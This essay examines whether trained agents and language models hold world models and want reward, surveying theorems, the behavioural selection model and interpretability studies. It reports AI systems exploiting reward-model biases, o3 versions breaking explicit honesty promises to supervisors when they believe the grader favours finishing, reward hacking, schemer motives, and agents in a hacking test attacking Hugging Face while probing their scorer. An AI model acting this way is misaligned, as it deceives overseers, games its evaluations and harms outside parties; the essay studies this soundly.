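The observer does this by giving the agent choices. Suppose the coffee robot's button works 70% of the time, the door closes again after each attempt, and the observer doesn't know the 70%. The observer tells the robot either to turn left first and then have at most k of its next ten presses open the door, or to turn right first and then have more than k open it. When k is 6, the first option has a 35% chance of success, so a good agent turns right. When k is 7, the first option has a 62% chance, so it turns left. The observer can infer from this switch that the probability is about 0.7.

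With a failure rate of 0.1, the formula limits the error for this button to 0.22 if the agent can handle 11 subgoals and to 0.07 if it can handle 101. Agents that pursue distant goals therefore need more accurate knowledge. Richens and colleagues also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their trained agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but they still recovered the probabilities with a low average error.

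The theorem doesn't apply to the original coffee robot, which has one task and can't take instructions. The theorem assumes a finite environment with fixed rules, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. Richens and colleagues also prove that an observer can't recover the probabilities from an agent that is good only at goals it must reach at the next step.

Even where the theorem applies, they say it shows that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. An enormous list that paired each instruction with the right first turn would also encode the 70%. But nothing in the list would work out what the button does, and a robot using it could no more press the button because of a belief than the original robot could. The theorem makes the belief condition easier to meet for capable, general agents, but one would still have to look inside them, as the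 Sokoban researchers did, to see whether the information guides their actions as a belief would.

Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent sees the full state of its environment and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, provided the failure rate is below one half. The result holds even for an agent that can't tell any states apart. Such an agent can succeed by choosing the right first turn and then moving at random until it has pressed the button often enough. It needs to know the odds, but it never finds out whether it has succeeded.

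As Cifuentes notes, this happens because the goals concern the true state of the environment, including parts the agent can't observe. If the goals concern only what the agent observes, the agent may not need to know the true probabilities. So a robot that can achieve any goal stated in terms of its own camera images might have learned nothing about the person sleeping behind the door.

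## Do language models trained by reinforcement learning want reward?

The coffee robot can hardly want reward, because nothing in it represents reward as something to get. A language model is different because it learns about rewards, grades and training from text before anyone scores its work.

A language model is a neural network that produces text one word or part of a word at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next word in an enormous quantity of human writing, which is called pretraining. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, an essay on AI safety, argues that models need to understand concepts such as honesty and helpfulness very early, and that these concepts are therefore more likely to shape their motives. It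 grants that a model could understand honesty without caring about it. Presumably, a model could also understand what a good grade is without caring about getting one.

*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), a study of language models that learn chess, lists the main forms the grader can take: a program that checks the answers, people who judge them, another language model that judges them, or a reward model, which is a network trained to predict how highly people would rate an answer. Reward is therefore usually an assessment of a piece of work, and "wanting reward" could mean wanting the grader's approval or wanting the number that reaches the training program.

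Many language models are trained without a critic. Proximal Policy Optimization, a common training method, uses one, but a newer method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, does not. The model writes several answers to the same question, and the method compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If four answers earn 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average is 0.5, so training makes the answers that earned 1 more likely and the others less likely. Even when there is a critic, developers normally drop it after training and keep only the part that generates text. Researchers who want to know what the finished model wants therefore have to study its behaviour or look for evaluations it developed in some other way.

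### What might training select?

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, who work on AI safety at Redwood Research, compare the possible motives in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (December 2025). They treat a model as containing many patterns of thought that can influence its actions. Training strengthens the patterns that lead to rewarded actions, and those patterns then influence the deployed model. To predict a model's motives, they ask which patterns would lead to actions that cause training to strengthen those patterns.

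Mallen's follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, describes three kinds of pattern that fit the model. Fitness-seekers want influence in deployment for its own sake, or want something that leads almost directly to it, such as reward. Schemers want that influence as a means to a long-term goal, which could be almost anything. Kludges pursue a mixture of things that happened to earn reward in training, such as flattering the user.

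In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, Mallen calls reward-seeking a natural hypothesis because reward is a simple goal and pursuing it requires no unnecessary reasoning about means. A schemer has to work out why a good score now would help it later. Evan Hubinger and colleagues discussed the possibility of scheming in 2019, as did the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in 2023. Turner's account fits kludges better, since he thinks reward strengthens whatever computation was running at the time. A model could also come to want something specific that usually earns reward, such as working code, much as the CoinRun agent may have come to want to reach the end of the level.

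These motives can all produce the same behaviour in training. To see where they differ, suppose a language model controls the coffee robot, and in training a grader reads a record of each morning and gives a 1 if the robot delivered coffee.

| What the model is after | It learns that the grader now prefers tea, but its owner still wants coffee | It learns that nobody will grade it again |
|---|---|---|
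| A high grade | Fetches tea | Has no grade to pursue |
| Coffee for its owner | Fetches coffee | Fetches coffee |
| Staying in use for the sake of a later goal | Fetches tea, if grades decide whether it stays in use | Does whatever serves the later goal |
| Nothing beyond its habits | Fetches coffee | Fetches coffee if the scene is familiar |

No single column separates all four possibilities. A model that fetches tea may want the grade for its own sake or for what the grade will bring, and one that fetches coffee may care about its owner or may just be doing what it always does.

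Mallen thinks people often overlook these differences when a model exploits a flaw in its grader, which researchers call reward hacking. A capable model that wanted reward would look for new ways to get it, whereas a kludge tuned to its training tasks probably wouldn't pursue an unfamiliar strategy well. He also admits that the behavioural selection model leaves out what happens when a model reflects on its own motives, which may matter more than selection. Human motives owe a great deal to culture as well as to natural selection, and he expects something similar of AI systems once they can communicate and remember better. If so, even a complete record of a model's rewards wouldn't be enough to establish what it wants.

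### A model that learned to please reward models

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic deliberately gave a language model an aim related to reward. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases, partly by imitation and partly by reinforcement learning. They held a few back, so the model had read about these but had never been rewarded for exploiting them.

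The language model exploited reward model biases that it had only read about. One was a preference for poems followed by an extra rhyme about the poem itself. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that the model added such a rhyme about 85% of the time.

A habit of repeating what had earned reward would not explain the extra rhymes, because they had never earned any. The model seems to combine a fact from the documents with a general tendency to do what reward models rate highly, much as Adams and Dickinson's rats combined two things they had learned separately. But the documents may instead have taught the model that AI assistants write this way, and it may be imitating them without trying to please anything.

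Lindsey and colleagues also broke the model's internal activity down into features, which are patterns that respond to recognisable things such as poetry or law. Features connected with reward-model biases were active in every dialogue between a user and the assistant, whatever its subject. In one test, suppressing these features cut the probability of the extra rhyme from about 48% to about 12%. In another, after listing some top law schools, the model urged the user to call the emergency services in 42% of 50 samples and to vote in 56%. Suppressing the features reduced these figures to 6% and 0%.

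The model's tendency to add chocolate to recipes, which training had directly rewarded, worked differently. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "chocolate". Features for reward-model biases contributed only weakly to this answer. Features for herbs and other cooking topics contributed more, and they led to chocolate without involving reward models. Even so, suppressing the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables". The model's tendency to suggest chocolate therefore looks like a mixture of habit and something closer to an aim, and the proportions may vary between behaviours.

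Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training with another model, Llama 3.3 70B. They replaced reinforcement learning with direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. They then gave the model 100 prompts for each of ten biases, five of which it had practised exploiting. The training increased exploitation of both the practised and unpractised biases. Training the model only to imitate high-scoring answers generalized less well to the unpractised biases, so models that have learned to score well with a grader on the same tasks may still differ in what they want.

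Sheshadri and colleagues also found a feature that was active when the model exploited many different biases. It responds to chemistry and machine learning too, and its activity alone doesn't show that it causes the behaviour.

These experiments are good evidence that a language model can have something like the aim of getting high scores from reward models. They are much weaker evidence that ordinary training produces that aim, because the researchers set out to instil it and wrote the documents that made it possible.

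### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for reward-seeking that nobody had deliberately trained into the model. It studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points during reinforcement learning that aimed to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training.

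They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader prefers. To change those beliefs, they trained two copies of the same version of the model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They used training instead of putting the claims in the prompt because a model might disbelieve a strange claim there, or recognise it as a test and do whatever it thinks the tester wants.

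Each copy then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise of honesty to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise, and each figure is based on about 300 runs.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

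The influence of the grader's supposed preference grew during training. When the late version believed that the grader favored honesty, it broke its promise less often than the early version did, so it had not simply become less honest.

The documents also had an unintended effect. Both copies of the early version broke their promises much less often than that version had before reading any documents. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much material about honesty made honesty more salient. Comparing the two copies removes this effect only if both sets of documents produced it equally.

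A version from late in training might also just be better at absorbing documents and acting on them. Højmark and colleagues tested this with documents about trivial matters of coding style, such as whether to use double quotes. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader against users or developers rose during training. When the documents described conflicts between other authorities and didn't involve the grader, the effect stayed flat or changed comparatively little. The trend was stronger in some tests than in others, but it is hard to explain by better absorption alone.

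Learning to reward-hack seems to strengthen a model's tendency to do what the grader prefers. Højmark and colleagues compared an ordinary copy of gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model, with a copy that had learned to reward-hack. Their documents shifted the ordinary copy's behaviour towards the grader's preference by 33 percentage points on average, and the reward-hacking copy's by 86.

This is the right kind of evidence of desire if desiring something means being disposed to do what one believes will bring it about. The researchers changed the model's belief about what would win the grader's approval, and its actions changed to match. But a model may also use the grader's preference as information about what its task is. Similarly, a new employee who learns how her firm assesses people may take the assessment as a guide to what the job is, without caring about her own rating. The documents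 make this less likely by describing separately what the leadership wants, but a model might still treat the grader as the more reliable guide.

A test like those of Ward and colleagues could help here. Suppose a model believed it would get full marks whatever it did. If it still broke its promise in order to finish, the grade was not its only reason. If it now kept the promise, it had probably been breaking it for the grade.

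Even that would not show why the model wanted the grade. Højmark and colleagues say their definition of reward-seeking covers both models that want approval for its own sake and models that want it to avoid modification or gain influence. They also say a model can seek reward in some situations and not in others. For example, it might think about graders in coding tasks that resemble its training and about the user's satisfaction in ordinary conversation.

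### Agents that studied their scorer

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI test of hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), investigators judged that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, based its findings on the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of their actions and written reasoning. The investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI tools that they describe as often unreliable, so their conclusion about the agents' motives is only an informed judgement.

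Understanding a scorer is usually a means to something else, so an agent's interest in the scorer doesn't show that it wants reward. According to METR, many of the agents had tasks that were impossible as set, and they shared the objective of getting a passing score anyway. Agents that wanted high scores for their own sake would behave this way, but so might agents that wanted to complete their task and thought a pass meant they had, or agents whose training had made them persist until something counted as a pass.

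Evaluation scores normally aren't used for training, so passing probably wouldn't have reinforced anything in the agents. In that respect they were like the deployed robot that keeps fetching coffee after its engineer has removed the reward. An observer who knew only that no reward was available could not have predicted what the agents did.

### Evaluations inside language models

Even if the critic is gone, a language model may still contain something that plays part of its role. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between pairs of options and studied the resulting rankings. GPT-4o ranked the options similarly across seven languages, and when the questions had altered punctuation and typing errors, so its choices were probably not just responses to particular words. This consistency doesn't show whether anything in the network represents one option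 as better than another.

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for such a representation in two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They drew pairs from a pool of 6,000 tasks, had each model choose which task to do, and calculated a score for each task from the choices. They then looked for a formula that would predict a task's score from the network's internal activity after reading it:

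predicted score = w · x + b.

Here x is a list of numbers describing the activity, w is a list of weights for those numbers, and b is a constant. Gilg and colleagues call w the preference vector. On tasks not used to fit the formula, its predictions correlated with Gemma's scores at 0.87 and with Qwen's at 0.94, where 1 would be perfect.

A formula could predict a model's preferences by detecting what a task is about, since a model may like maths and dislike requests for harmful advice. To check this, the researchers kept the tasks the same and changed Gemma's preferences by telling it to play an evil character. They compared 500 harmful tasks with harmless tasks on the same topics. The table gives the average rating of the harmful tasks minus that of the harmless ones.

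| Source of the rating | Default assistant | Evil character |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma's internal activity | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| A separate program that encodes the text | −3.23 | −1.01 |

When the character's preferences reversed, the rating based on Gemma's activity changed sign, but the rating based on the text did not. The formula also predicted the effects of smaller changes. When a prompt described a model as adoring cheese, the formula predicted its new preference for tasks involving cheese.

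The researchers then changed Gemma's choices by adding the vector to the activity for one task and subtracting it from the activity for the other. The probability that Gemma chose a task rose from about 1% when they subtracted the vector most strongly to about 99% when they added it most strongly. A random vector of the same size had no effect.

Unlike a discarded critic, Gemma's preference vector picks out something in the finished model, responds to the options before the model chooses, and affects the choice. Editing Gemma seems to change how favourably it treats a task. This is closer to changing a desire than the edit to the maze-solving agent, which seemed to change where the agent took the cheese to be.

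However, nothing in the experiment connects the vector with expected reward, so it isn't a value function in the technical sense. Butlin, who supervised the work, thinks the result has more to do with how language models represent characters than with reinforcement learning. The vector found using the default assistant also steered Gemma's choices when the model played six other characters. It weakly predicted the evil character's preferences too (a correlation of 0.24), even though those tended to run against the assistant's.

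It is therefore unclear whose preferences these are. An actor playing Macbeth doesn't want the crown, and we can say so because he has his own wants offstage. Gilg and colleagues looked for preferences that stay the same whichever character the model plays, and found no clear sign of them. We may have to say that only the character wants something, or that the model's wants depend on the character it is playing.

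The vector may also measure something broader than preference, because it distinguishes true statements from false ones. So far, the causal result holds for only one model. Similar edits to Qwen did not have a comparable effect, and a formula fitted to Qwen's default assistant was useless for a version of Qwen that further training had made sadistic.

### Are statements, thoughts and causes equally good evidence?

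Højmark and colleagues quote a version of o3 that named evaluators and graders as its ultimate priority, above the user's instructions. Such a statement is weaker evidence of a motive when it comes from a language model than when it comes from a person. The model has learned from a great deal of writing about AI, including speculation that AI systems want reward, and it can produce the sentence whether or not it has the motive. Statements and choices that favour users can also mislead. In another example, a model decided to follow the users' preference because graders would reward that, but someone who saw only its choice would have taken it for loyalty to users. The researchers picked these examples for their clarity, so the examples don't show how common either case is.

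Reasoning that a model writes while working on a task is better evidence than a general statement it makes about itself, because the reasoning may be part of how the model chooses what to do. But the written reasoning leaves out a lot. In tests that Højmark and colleagues designed to bring out reward-seeking, two versions of o3 reasoned about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, the model took such actions without writing about the grader. When a model does write about the grader, its next action often doesn't clearly follow from that reasoning.

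A model can also think about its grader for many reasons. A student who wonders what the examiner is looking for may want praise, a place at university, or just to know whether she has understood the question. Early in training, versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and adapted their answers accordingly. This shows that the idea of a grader had some influence on their answers, but a model that wanted only to be useful might also try to guess how people would judge its answer.

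Evidence of a causal effect on choice is better than either, if we know what the intervention changed. Changing a model's belief about the grader leaves its motives intact, so how it acts on the new belief is evidence of those motives. Suppressing a feature shows that the feature contributes to the behaviour, but the feature could represent either the fact that reward models score rhymes highly or a tendency to produce whatever they score highly. Adding a vector is a more direct intervention, which makes the result easier to misread, because a large change to the right part of a network might force a choice that has nothing to do with preference. Gilg and colleagues' steering result is stronger evidence because the same vector also predicted choices the model made without steering.

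By that standard, the late version of o3 wanted the grader's approval in some coding tasks, at least if wanting is a disposition to act on one's beliefs. On a pleasure-based theory, the same results show very little, because they concern what the model did and not how anything felt to it. The results also don't show that the released o3 wants approval, because it had further training. Safety training might remove the motive, or it might only teach the model that graders reward honesty too. Højmark and colleagues warn that a model that still seeks approval could do as well on an ordinary honesty test as one that no longer does.
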